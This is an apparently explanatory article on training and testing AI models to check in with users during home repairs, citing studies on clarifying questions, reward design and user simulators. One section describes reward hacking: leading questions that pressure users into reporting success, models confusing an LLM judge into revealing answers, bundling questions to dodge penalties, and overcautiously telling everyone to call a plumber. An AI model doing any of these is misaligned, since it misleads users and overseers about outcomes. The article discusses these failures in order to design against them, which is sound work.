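Heckerman and colleagues use a fuel gauge to show which part of the old evidence to carry over. A gauge that reads empty may be working or stuck. Filling the tank changes the fuel level but not the condition of the gauge, so their model treats the fuel levels before and after filling separately and keeps the gauge's condition the same. Breese and Heckerman call this *persistence*. If the gauge still reads empty after the tank is filled, it is probably stuck. At the sink, if the tissue is still wet after two repairs, the assistant should consider whether the water is running down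 from higher up, in which case the joint was never the source.

### Keeping track of what has failed

All of these methods depend on remembering what the person has already tried. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested this with a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. A model saw eight sensor readings and named a fault. If it was wrong, it chose an action, such as descaling the machine, and one new reading, then guessed again, for up to ten turns.

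Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right fault on its first guess in more than 60% of attempts. Someone guessing at random without repeating a wrong answer would find the fault in five turns on average, and nine at most. Three Nemotron models, whose weights anyone can download, still ran out of turns far more often than the commercial models. When the researchers gave these three a list of the faults already tried and those still possible, they ran out in fewer than 8% of attempts.

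The commercial models almost never ran out, so they may not need such a list, but the person under the sink might. A message like "We've ruled out the nut. That leaves the hose and the washer" takes a few seconds to read and gives them a chance to say that they never tightened the nut.

McCabe and colleagues also found that when a model gave varying first diagnoses for the same readings, it took 4.85 turns to find the fault, compared with 2.46 when its first answers were consistent. An assistant whose first diagnoses vary has little reason to send someone on a ten-minute repair and should look for a good question to ask instead. The models in this test had sensor readings, which are more dependable than a person's description of a drip.

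Some reports don't match any cause on the assistant's list. In *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026), ten models guided a simulated operator through factory troubleshooting charts. The operator sometimes mentioned a symptom that the chart didn't cover, or asked about something else. The models had instructions not to pick a step in such cases. They invented a step in only 2.2% to 8.6% of cases, but in 15.7% to 67.4% they gave a real step from the chart that nothing in the operator's message supported.

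Gil de Avalle and colleagues call this *forced mapping*, and note that checking the step against the manual won't catch the mistake, because the step is in the manual. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, but it's easy to imagine the same mistake at home. If the person writes "The water's brown and it smells", an assistant with three causes in mind may tell them to reseat the washer. The assistant should instead say that brown, smelly water doesn't fit a bad joint, and ask where the water is coming from.

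### What silence can mean

The person may never write again after receiving the last set of steps. They may have finished the job, given up, or run into trouble, or they may still be working, and the assistant can't tell which.

How much the assistant can infer from silence depends on what it asked for. Suppose it tells 100 people "Write back if the tissue comes away wet", and 10 of them have a leak. Six of those 10 write back, and five of the other 90 write to say thanks. Of the 89 people who stay silent, four have a leak, so silence has lowered the chance of a leak from 10% to 4.5%. If the message had ended with "Let me know how it goes", and people with and without leaks were equally likely to reply, silence would have left the chance at 10%.

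Even 4.5% is too high where a leak could come through a ceiling, and some of the people who don't reply will never have done the test. Before a dangerous step, the assistant should therefore ask the user to wait until they have reported the result, for example, "Leave the pipes connected until you've told me what comes out of the tap."

The assistant should also plan for people who give up. Someone who stops after step 12 has a half-connected tap and two closed valves. That is safe as long as nobody opens a valve, so the instructions can include "If you stop partway, leave both valves closed and put a note on them."

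### Writing a message that may be the last

If the person may not come back, the last message has to include the help they would have asked for. For steps 16 to 18 of the tap job, the assistant could write:

> Open both valves slowly. If water sprays or runs, close them at once and write to me. Otherwise, dry the joints, wait five minutes, and press a tissue against each one. If every tissue stays dry, you're finished. If one gets wet, close that valve, tighten the nut a little, and test again. If it's still wet, leave the valve closed and tell me which joint it is, where the water first appears, and what you've tried. A photo of the whole joint would help.

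The first paragraph has a stop condition. The last gives the remedy with the best ratio, then lists what to report if it fails. With those facts, the assistant can choose between the hose and the washer without asking more questions.

Adding a remedy makes the message longer for everyone, including people whose taps don't leak. If 10% of new taps leak and tightening the nut stops 30% of the leaks, the extra sentence helps three people in 100. At five seconds each, all 100 spend about eight minutes reading it. If the three would otherwise have returned to the chat and spent two minutes each there, the sentence saves six minutes. But if one of them would have said nothing and later lost 40 minutes to a rotting cabinet, it saves 44. The sentence is worth including mainly for people who would not have come back. The remedy for a rare fault that anyone would notice and report can wait until someone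 reports it.

### When someone returns hours later

A person who writes "ok it's still doing it" in the evening may have closed the valve at noon or let the joint drip all day. The assistant should first ask about the present: "Is water coming out now, and is that valve open or closed?" If the answer is bad, it should help the person make the situation safe again before asking anything else.

After that, the assistant needs to know what has changed since the last message. The rule about deleting old observations applies here too, because the person may have tried another repair or someone else in the house may have used the tap. "What have you done to it since we last spoke?" covers both better than "Did you tighten the nut?", which prompts a "yes" and leaves out any other change. The assistant should ask how much time has passed only when it matters, for instance if the sealant needs a day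 to cure.

Some people return with a different question, such as how to get sealant off their hands. The assistant should answer that first. If they never reported the result of the tissue test, it can then add one question about whether the joints stayed dry. If they mention that they have been washing up all afternoon and the cabinet is dry, it doesn't need to ask.

### Messages that the assistant starts

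An assistant that can message the person first doesn't have to wait for them to return. ChatGPT can now do this in a limited way. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users can ask it in a conversation to schedule a one-time or repeated task, and it notifies them on their phone or by email. For example, someone could write, "Ask me tomorrow morning whether the sealant has set."

Because of its limits, the feature suits a check the next day better than one in five minutes. Free users can have three active tasks and need a paid plan to set an exact time rather than a period such as the morning. Scheduled tasks also don't work in voice chats, which are the easiest to use with wet hands. A kitchen timer is simpler for the five-minute tissue test.

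OpenAI has also tried messages whose content ChatGPT chooses. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a preview that researched updates for users based on their chats and connected apps, with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". In June 2026, OpenAI launched a page where users can pause, edit and delete their scheduled tasks, as Engadget reported in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI ChatGPT Launches New Scheduled Tasks Page* reported that OpenAI also said it would end ChatGPT Pulse within 14 days and suggested that people set up daily briefings instead. Users choose the topics and timing of a scheduled briefing.

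ChatGPT can also watch for changes, such as the delivery of a parcel. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes a similar tool, SentinelStep, which repeats a check at sensible intervals until a condition is true. In tests on simulated websites, it raised an agent's success rate on two-hour tasks from 5.6% to 38.9%. But a program like this needs something it can check for itself. Without a leak sensor, for example, it can't check a joint under a sink and would have to ask the person.

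A message that made sense when the assistant planned it may be wrong by the time it arrives. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a system that plans to wish someone luck on the morning of an interview and still sends the message after the interview is cancelled the evening before. Yang proposes that the system check every planned message against the latest conversation just before sending it. For longer gaps, it should schedule only a time to decide whether to write, and compose any message then. Users should be able to cancel planned contact, and the system should respect quiet hours and limits on how often it writes. If the person has since written that a plumber is coming, the assistant should drop its question about the sealant.

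### Helpful follow-ups and nagging

A follow-up also takes time from people whose tap is fine. In the group of 100, suppose the assistant writes the next morning to the 89 silent people and half of them reply. If each of the 89 spends half a minute reading or answering, the follow-up takes about 45 minutes of people's time and finds two of the four leaks. That is worthwhile if hearing about each leak then saves more than about 22 minutes, as it easily could if the leak is above a neighbour's ceiling.

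A second reminder is much harder to justify. If only a tenth of the people who ignored the first message answer the next one, finding each leak takes nearly two hours of other people's time. One follow-up is usually enough, and a small drip over a tiled floor doesn't warrant any.

An assistant's reason for sending a message may matter as much as how many it sends. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a tutor that could see learners' written work and offered help when it found evidence of an error. It sent no message after 96% of its analyses, and eight of the 40 learners never received one. The others received about four messages each and rated them as supportive, not as interruptions. Of the 12 learners who wanted more messages, 11 had already received some. The paper also cites earlier assistants that sent messages when the user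 was inactive, which people sometimes found disruptive.

This is awkward for an assistant in a chat, which often has only inactivity to go on, whereas the tutor could see a mistake on the page. Learners may also have welcomed the messages because there were few of them. It therefore seems better to tie a follow-up to a known event in the job, such as the end of the curing time, than to a period of silence.

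Developers also have a reason to send follow-ups that don't help, because a message that brings someone back to the app counts as use even if they didn't need it. OpenAI says connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a weekly update the user didn't ask for, though they can pause or delete it. Yang's framework has an optional limit on silence, after which the system must send a message if the user's settings allow contact, even if it would otherwise have stayed silent. That might suit a companion app, but after a finished repair it would produce messages with no purpose.

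The simplest safeguard is to send follow-ups only to people who ask for them. But someone careful enough to ask for a reminder is also more likely to check the joint without one, while someone who would leave it dripping won't think to ask. The assistant can therefore offer a follow-up once, before the last steps, and only when a late leak would do real damage: "Shall I ask you tomorrow morning whether the joints are still dry?" If the person says no, it should include the check in the instructions and not follow up.

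## How can check-in behaviour be trained?

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which they score its replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A check-in is hard to score because it takes effort from the person immediately, while any benefit comes several turns later.

Suppose a rater compares three answers to someone who wants to replace a tap. The first gives all 18 steps. The second gives four steps and asks what comes out of the old tap. The third gives all 18 steps and ends with "Let me know how it goes!" The first looks more complete than the second, and the rater never finds out that the reply to the second would have revealed a leaking valve. The third may score best, although no reply to it would change the advice. The *credit problem* is working out which earlier message deserves the credit for a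 later result.

Showing the rater the whole job solves only part of the problem. In the earlier valve example, 5 of 100 jobs have a leak, and the check-in reveals 4 of them. It saves 40 minutes in each of those 4 jobs, minus the minute it takes to answer, and wastes a minute in each of the other 96. A rater who picked the better conversation each time would prefer the one without a check-in in 96 of the 100 jobs, yet checking in saves about 41 minutes in total, even after subtracting the time spent on false alarms. Training therefore has to account for how much each outcome matters, as well as which one was better.

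### Rating a reply by what comes next

In October 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi made an early attempt to look beyond a single reply in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that raters who see only one reply prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. They used factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways, and simulated a user for each accepted answer. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the model then answered. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer won any tie, so a clarifying question was preferred only if it improved the result.

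With Llama 3 as the base model, this training reached 36.5 on F1, a measure of how well the model's answers matched the accepted ones, compared with 30.9 for training on ratings of single replies. Both models always asked a question. Training a model to recognise when it needed to ask was harder than training it to ask a good question. When Zhang and colleagues let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked 57% of the time and scored only 29.1.

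Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The value of the reply was then

average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity rating)

In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply gave a full program based on several guesses, and another asked about the user's preferences. A language model that judged helpfulness rated the program higher, although the program was wrong. Judging the replies by what they led to reversed the ranking, because the question led to a program that passed every test.

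The trained model, based on Llama 3.1, solved 16.5% of the maths problems in simulated conversations. The original model solved 11.0%, or 12.5% when given written instructions to ask more questions. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of the three versions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people took 10.4% less time.

However, these people had to stay for at least eight turns, so they couldn't leave early, as someone under a sink might. Questions that only prolong a conversation could also raise the interactivity rating. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

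Both methods mainly train the model to ask questions before it answers. *CollabLLM* also covers feedback on a draft in progress, but the model can see that draft in the conversation. Neither study included a user who went away to do something and came back with a result.

### Rewarding questions whose answers matter

A model also has to use the answers it gets. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only the final result can teach a model to ignore those answers. In a medical test, replacing every answer from the simulated patient with "Unknown" lowered the score by 10.75 points before training but by only 5.5 after it, so the trained model relied less on the patient's answers.

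Zou and colleagues explain this as a circular problem. A good question earns credit only if the model uses the answer, and the model can't learn to use answers if its questions reveal nothing useful. Their method labels each question by whether it revealed something new, then shifts credit within the conversation towards the questions that did. It can also label whether the model's confidence in the true answer rose after each reply. On the harder version of a troubleshooting test, with Qwen2.5-14B playing the user, the two labels together raised success from 21.3% to 42.3%. The test's questions are about an existing fault, so they resemble the ones an assistant asks after a bad report.

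The method also raised the average score on the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* from 0.20 to 0.50, with GPT-4o as the user. As the score rose, the agent used its own tools more and relied less on the user to carry out repairs. That helps a phone company's agent, but an assistant helping someone fix a sink has no tools of its own for the repair.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a turn according to how much the reply changes what the model does next:

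1. The model attempts each task five times, with GPT-4o-mini as the user.
2. After each reply from the user or a tool, the method records how probable the model's actual next message was.
3. It recalculates that probability with the reply replaced by "No information found."
4. The turn that brought the reply earns the difference between the two.
5. The method adds this reward to the one for completing the task. The information reward counts most when all five attempts got the same score, and less as their scores diverge.

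In symbols, the information reward for a turn is

average over the next message's tokens of [log P(token | reply shown) − log P(token | reply hidden)]

where a token is a word or part of a word.

The last step in the list matters because in this kind of training the model learns by comparing its attempts. If all five fail, it has no better attempt to imitate. Early in training on *τ²-Bench*, this happened in about three quarters of the groups of five attempts for Qwen2.5-7B. With the information reward, the model can still learn in which failed attempts it asked something useful.

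| *τ²-Bench* tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Best other training method | InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 14.4% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| Retail | 13.1% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Airline | 7.5% | 15.0% | 16.3% |

The gains over the best alternative are around one percentage point, and elsewhere Kong and colleagues give the airline result as 15.0%, which would be no gain. The method did better on other tasks, such as writing code with a user, where it passed 53.4% of the hidden tests, compared with 45.7%.

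InfoPO can reward a question at any point in a task, including a check-in halfway through a phone repair. But in a set of shorter tasks where the researchers tracked rewards turn by turn, the rewarded turns moved towards the start of the conversation as training went on. The model learned to clarify first and then act, which is different from checking in partway through a task, such as stopping before step 5 to ask about the valves.

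The information reward also leaves out how much damage an error would do. Suppose the person always answers truthfully, the model's guesses match the real frequencies, and each answer leads to a different next instruction. For simplicity, treat that instruction as a single token. On average, asking about a valve with a 5% chance of leaking earns

0.05 × log(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log(1/0.95) = 0.20

Asking about a tap with a 30% chance of being crooked earns 0.61, three times as much as asking about the valve. Yet in the earlier example, only the valve check was worth the interruption. The model has to learn from the rest of the reward which errors are serious.

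### Charging for questions

The simplest way to discourage needless questions is to subtract a fixed amount for each one. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, tried this with the reward

task success − *w* × number of turns that need the user

A larger *w* reduced the demands on the user but could also reduce success. The researchers think the final score gave the model too little guidance on how to ask better questions. They got a better balance by first training the model on examples of good planning and then penalising two user turns in a row, since the model should gather information between them.

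That penalty would be a problem at the sink, because the assistant should immediately ask a more specific question if the person answers "yes, I think so".

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) based the penalty for asking a question on the effort of answering it. They made the requests in software and research tasks vague, and GPT-5-Nano simulated a user who knew the missing details. The agent earned a bonus of 0.05 if the user could easily answer every question from what they already knew. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user, such as reading documentation.

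When the task was to find the code to change, user effort stayed low in 75.6% of sessions after this training, compared with 37.8% after training without the penalty. The agent trained with the penalty also did slightly better at the task. A penalty can therefore reduce bad questions without reducing success, at least when it distinguishes easy questions from difficult ones.

In a study with 33 programmers, participants said the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. Some still complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones, and it asked more high-effort questions than the untrained models did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort.

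These penalties suit questions about what the user wants. A check-in nearly always requires the person to look at something, so it would often fall into the group with the highest penalty. For offline work, the penalty should depend on how long the look takes, so asking someone to glance at a tap should carry a smaller penalty than asking them to crawl back under the sink with a torch.

Training can also adjust a price automatically. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained an agent to handle complaints about food deliveries. It could offer vouchers, but was supposed to do so in fewer than 30% of conversations. Qwen2.5-32B played customers with personalities drawn from real service records. The reward was

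customer satisfaction + quality of each turn − *λ* × voucher

where *λ* is the price of a voucher. After each training step, a controller raised the price if the agent was giving too many vouchers and lowered it if the agent was giving too few.

| Price of a voucher | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted during training | 30.8% | 2.74 |

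The same base model trained only to imitate past conversations gave vouchers in 41.7% of cases and scored 2.00 for satisfaction. On the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the model trained with the full method solved 14.9%, compared with 10.5% for the imitation-only model.

Gao and colleagues penalised vouchers, not questions, so their results show how to control a cost rather than how to train a check-in, either before or during the work. A developer could replace the voucher limit with a limit on the average number of check-ins per job, and the controller would adjust the penalty to meet it. Someone would still have to choose that limit based on how often the jobs go wrong and how badly.

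### Asking the user or checking with tools

Some questions shouldn't go to the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a later flight. Only the customer knows what "later" means, but the agent can find the ticket number in the airline's records. Of 19,022 moments the researchers classified in customer-service tasks, 89.1% involved information about the outside world and 10.9% information from the user.

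Their method, *uncertainty routing*, chooses between asking the user, checking with tools and acting. At each step, a language model suggests five interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the next action under each. The method then calculates two kinds of uncertainty:

- **Uncertainty about the goal** is the entropy of the averaged predictions minus the average entropy of the separate ones. It is high when different goals call for different actions.
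- **Uncertainty about the world** is the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is high when the next action is unclear even if the goal is known.

An agent can be uncertain about the user's goal or about the state of the world. In the tap job, it is uncertain about the goal if the person may want to keep the old hoses or replace them, and each choice clearly leads to a different step. It is uncertain about the world if the person definitely wants new hoses but a valve may be leaking. If uncertainty about the goal is above a threshold, the agent asks the user. If only uncertainty about the world is above the threshold, it checks with its tools. Otherwise, it acts.

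The researchers trained only the model that writes the questions. Its reward is how much the user's answer raises the probability of the user's true goal or of the correct next action. Qwen3-8B played a user who gave details only when asked precise, relevant questions. The full system completed 28.2% of retail and airline tasks on average, compared with 17.4% for the basic agent and 23.6% for the best earlier method.

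Li and colleagues set the thresholds separately, using 240 labelled decisions, so training didn't teach the agent when to ask. The agent can ask the user questions at any step, but they are about what the user wants. They don't cover the valve example, where the missing fact is about the world and only the user can look. An assistant for offline work needs a fourth option, which is to ask the person to inspect something.

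### A reward for offline tasks

No published method seems to train exactly this behaviour. A reward for it could combine the costs from the earlier sections, all in minutes:

*R* = *W* − *k·n* − *D* − *H*

*W* is the value of finishing the job, or zero if the person doesn't finish. *k* is the penalty for each check-in, *n* is the number of check-ins, *D* is the time spent redoing work, and *H* is the harm, such as water damage, converted into minutes. A fuller version would base the penalty on the time each check-in actually takes.

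Suppose the assistant could check in after any of the first 17 steps of the tap job. For a beginner, asking about the valves saves an average of 4.6 minutes of redoing and harm. Say that asking about the joints saves 3 minutes, and asking at each of the other 15 places saves 0.3. The table gives the change in *R* compared with never asking:

| What the assistant does | Price of 0.1 minutes | Price of 1 minute | Price of 5 minutes |
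|---|---|---|---|
| Asks at all 17 places | **+10.4** | −4.9 | −72.9 |
| Asks about the valves and joints | +7.4 | **+5.6** | −2.4 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Training pushes the model towards the highest number in each column. If the penalty for each check-in is too low, the model asks too often, and if it is too high, the model never asks. If a check-in really takes a minute, asking too often leaves the person 4.9 minutes worse off than not asking at all. A model that never asks misses the 5.6 minutes that two good questions would have saved.

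The penalty for checking in shouldn't outweigh the benefit of a check that protects someone from injury. For steps that need such a check, the training program could give the whole job the lowest possible score if the assistant lets the person continue without a confirmed result.

### Which jobs to train on

To calculate this reward, the training program needs a record of what actually happened. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which the agent trains on dual-control tasks and a program scores the result. In the tap example, the program would track the state of each valve and joint. The user simulator should receive only what a person would notice, and only when the simulated user looks.

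Some training jobs need hidden errors, such as a valve that still leaks after the user has closed it. If every simulated user follows every step perfectly, a check-in never prevents anything and the model learns to stop asking. But if half the jobs contain a leak, the model will learn to expect leaks everywhere. Developers can include extra faults so that the model sees enough of them, then give those jobs less weight to match how often such faults occur in practice.

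Other tasks need simulated users who say "done" when the step has failed. The strict user in the study by Li and colleagues suggests how to build them. The simulated user says yes when asked "Is it fine?", but if asked to open the tap and count the drips, it looks and reports three. The model can then learn that asking for a specific observation is more useful than asking whether everything is fine.

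The training set also needs experts who want no check-ins. Sun and colleagues gave their simulated users 20 different preferences, including one for no questions, and penalised the agent for ignoring them. For offline work, the model should learn to give such a user a self-check at a risky step. Simulated users must sometimes apply these self-checks and sometimes skip them, or the model can't learn when a self-check is enough. Some users should also leave without saying so, so that the model learns to give the important warnings before they go.

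Finally, the model needs jobs where asking is useless because every answer leads to the same next instruction. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) reports that training taught an agent what to ask more readily than when to stop. Zhang and colleagues' tie rule would help, since a reply without a check-in would win whenever the outcome was the same.

### How a model could game the reward

If the score depends on what the user reports, the model can raise it by getting people to say that the job went well. "The water should be off now, so you're ready for step 5, right?" will get more agreement than an open question, whether or not the valve leaks. *RLHS* (2025) describes a similar problem with advice about purchases, where ratings given straight after a conversation may reward a chatbot for raising the user's expectations. It therefore simulates the result of the purchase before asking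 for a rating. For the tap, the score should come from the program's record of the valves and joints, and the user's opinion should be used only to score how annoying the assistant was.

A model can also exploit the language model that judges it. In a puzzle game studied by Yao and colleagues, models learned to write long answers that confused the judge into revealing the solution or giving undeserved credit. When a different model was the judge, an agent trained with an earlier method kept 15% of its training score, while one trained with Yao and colleagues' method kept 58%.

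Kong and colleagues tested whether the information reward encourages vague questions that draw long replies. Targeted questions made up 58.8% of the highest-scoring turns, compared with 12.4% for generic open ones. The researchers had reduced the information reward as the task scores diverged, and generic questions became much more common without this reduction.

A fixed penalty per check-in can also be exploited, because the model can put six questions into one message and be penalized only once, even though people often answer only part of such a message. Basing the penalty on the user's time removes most of the advantage. The model could also avoid all redone work and harm by telling every user to call a plumber, so *W* has to be large enough to make ordinary jobs worth attempting.

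### Training compared with written instructions

A developer can also just tell the model when to check in. For home repairs, the instructions might be:

> Before a step that opens a water supply or can't be undone, ask the user to test the previous result and tell you what they see. After other steps, tell the user how to check the result themselves instead. Don't ask for an update when the answer wouldn't change your advice.

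This takes almost no effort to try. The developer can read it, correct it the same day, and let users override parts of it. A trained habit is harder to inspect and may carry over into conversations where it doesn't belong.

In the experiments, training usually worked better than instructions on the same model. When Wu and colleagues instructed Llama to ask more questions, it became repetitive, and one participant complained of getting "the same questions over and over". People using the trained version finished in 15.6% less time. In the routing study, the smallest Qwen3 model completed 22.5% of tasks when it wrote questions from instructions alone and 28.2% after training.

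But a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 28.8% in the same role with instructions only. All the training experiments used fairly small models, and the leading models of 2026 already complete nearly all the telecom tasks on which these methods scored between 15% and 50%. Strong models may therefore need less training to follow a good rule about check-ins, although *Before You Continue* found that even recent ones rarely ask about missing facts on their own.

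It makes sense for the developer to start with written instructions and test the model on simulated jobs with hidden errors and false reports. If the model still doesn't check the valves or keeps asking about the crooked tap, the developer can train it on the same jobs.

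## How can check-in behaviour be tested?

A developer who has trained a model to check in, or given it written instructions to do so, still has to test whether people's repairs go better. The test needs to measure wasted time as well as finished jobs, because an assistant that asks after every step may waste the most time even if it helps people finish the most jobs.

### What to measure

A test of the tap job needs at least seven measures:

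| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Final success | Whether the tap runs and every joint stays dry |
| Harm | Spilled water, ruined parts and injuries |
| Time to detect an error | Minutes from the mistake until someone knows about it |
| Steps redone | Steps the person repeats because the error came to light late |
| Number of check-ins | Stops, and questions at each stop |
| Useful check-ins | Share of check-ins that changed what happened next |
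| Burden | Time spent replying, and the person's own rating of the interruptions |

Check-in behaviour should be tested with more than one measure, because one can miss a benefit that another shows. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 people prepared three simple recipes and applied a tourniquet. On first attempts, people made errors in 18.4% of steps with paper instructions and 16.4% with an assistant in an augmented-reality headset. Yet they completed 29% of the tasks with paper and 70% with the assistant. They were also slower with the assistant, taking 187 seconds compared with 144. The study was small, but step errors alone would have shown hardly any benefit from the assistant.

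Harm should be measured separately from success because a job can reach its goal and still do damage along the way, as when a tap works but the cabinet below it is soaked. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that must always hold at least $20. An agent that empties the account has broken the rule, even if a refund later restores the balance. One model tested, Qwen3.8-27B, reached its goals in 42.0% of runs but did so without breaking any rule in only 32.7%.

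This example shows the problem with measuring only success. It uses the savings from the earlier reward example, in which each check-in takes one minute, and assumes that a beginner without check-ins loses 15 minutes per job to redone work and damage. The success rates, like the other figures, are invented.

| What the assistant does | Successful jobs | Minutes of redoing and damage | Minutes including replies |
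|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 85% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Asks about the valves and joints | 94% | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Asks at all 17 places | 97% | 2.9 | 19.9 |

Ranked by success, the assistant that asks everywhere comes first. Ranked by total time, it comes last.

The share of useful check-ins can be misleading in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of a valve with a 5% chance of leaking, the check-in is worth making, yet it changes the instruction in only about 9 of 100 jobs, and about 5 of those changes are false alarms. A low share is a warning sign only if the errors the check-ins catch would also do little harm.

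*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, uses a score that falls if an agent asks too much or too little:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- recall = gaps in the agent's information that its questions fill ÷ all the gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If only the valves and joints need a check-in, an assistant that asks at all 17 places scores 0.21, and one that asks at just those two scores 1. Asking only about the valves scores 0.67, and so does asking only about the joints, even though the valve check saves more time.

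Precision also depends on listing the right questions in advance. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as online shopping. It reported precision separately from the main score, so that agents wouldn't be penalised for asking sensible questions that weren't on the list. In successful tasks, agents asked all the necessary questions, and 80% to 91% of the questions they asked were on the list. In failed tasks, they asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. Agents that asked more questions did not always do better.

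For check-ins, it seems better to score the minutes saved and lost, which needs no list of approved questions, and to count injuries separately.

### How reliable are simulated users?

Running thousands of repairs with real people would be slow and expensive, so most tests use a user simulator. The simulator's own mistakes can spoil the result.

For *τ²-Bench*, Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation and mark where the simulated user had broken its instructions, misused a tool or said something unnatural. An error counted as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

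| Type of support | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |

Critical errors appeared in three telecom conversations and six retail ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in total errors is less likely to be chance. Barres and colleagues credit telecom's lower error rate to the mock phone, which limits what the simulated user can do and gives it a definite reading to report. In a later test from the same family, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), reviewers found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

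This reliability is a drawback for testing check-ins. A simulated user that correctly reads and reports the phone's status will seldom say "fine" when something is wrong, so an assistant that believes every report can do very well on the telecom tasks. Even the difficult users that TIPER searches for may not invent facts.

False reports sometimes occur by accident. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a simulated customer who says "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now" but never uses the tool, so the phone stays in airplane mode. In 54 of 658 telecom conversations, the simulated user failed to make a change that the solution required. In 23 of those, a language model judging the user found nothing wrong. A test of false reports needs to produce them at a known rate and catch them by checking a program's record of the true state.

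The most common fault that Jain and Sandhu found was that simulated users gave information before the agent asked for it, even though they were instructed to wait. This hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. If a simulated user announces that the hot valve is still dripping, the assistant has no need to check in, so the test will undervalue assistants that do.

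The choice of simulator also affected the main result. With GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout, average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which of seven models played the user. A developer comparing two assistants should test both with the same simulated users, preferably several.

### When the assistant's wording changes the user

A simulated user may behave differently with two assistants, even when both are tested with the same simulator. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated user 500 long booking jobs, each with a fixed order of options to try. In one job, the user had to ask for up to five car models in turn. The researchers changed only the wording of the assistant's replies and counted how often the simulated user followed the job's instructions exactly.

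| What the assistant's reply contained | Basic simulator | Simulator that keeps notes |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the task and whether it succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Only success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Every option tried so far with that tool | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| The latest attempt, plus other suggestions if it failed | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| The latest attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

Teja and colleagues explain that the assistant's reply serves as a memory for the simulator. In one job, when the reply gave only the task and the outcome, the simulated user gave up on getting a taxi after the assistant had tried three of the five models. When the reply also named the model the assistant had just tried, the user went on to the fourth and got a taxi.

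This would distort a comparison of check-ins. An assistant that replies "Good, the hot valve is off. Now do the cold one" might do better than one that replies "Good" because repeating the valve's state helps the simulator keep track of the task. A real person may benefit from the reminder too, but they can also see the valve.

In the right-hand column, the simulator wrote down what it had tried, how that had turned out and what to do next before each message. The replies then made little difference. These results are for Qwen3 235B. The same method made a much smaller model worse, so a developer should check that the method works with their chosen simulator.

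### Simulated users and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the same 165 customer-service tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

The people were less helpful to the agent than the simulators were. They wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were more likely to complain when the agent made a mistake. The simulators gave more details at once and politely tried another approach. An assistant tested only on simulated users like these has rarely had to handle short replies such as "yeah" or "still doing it".

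Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not help. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

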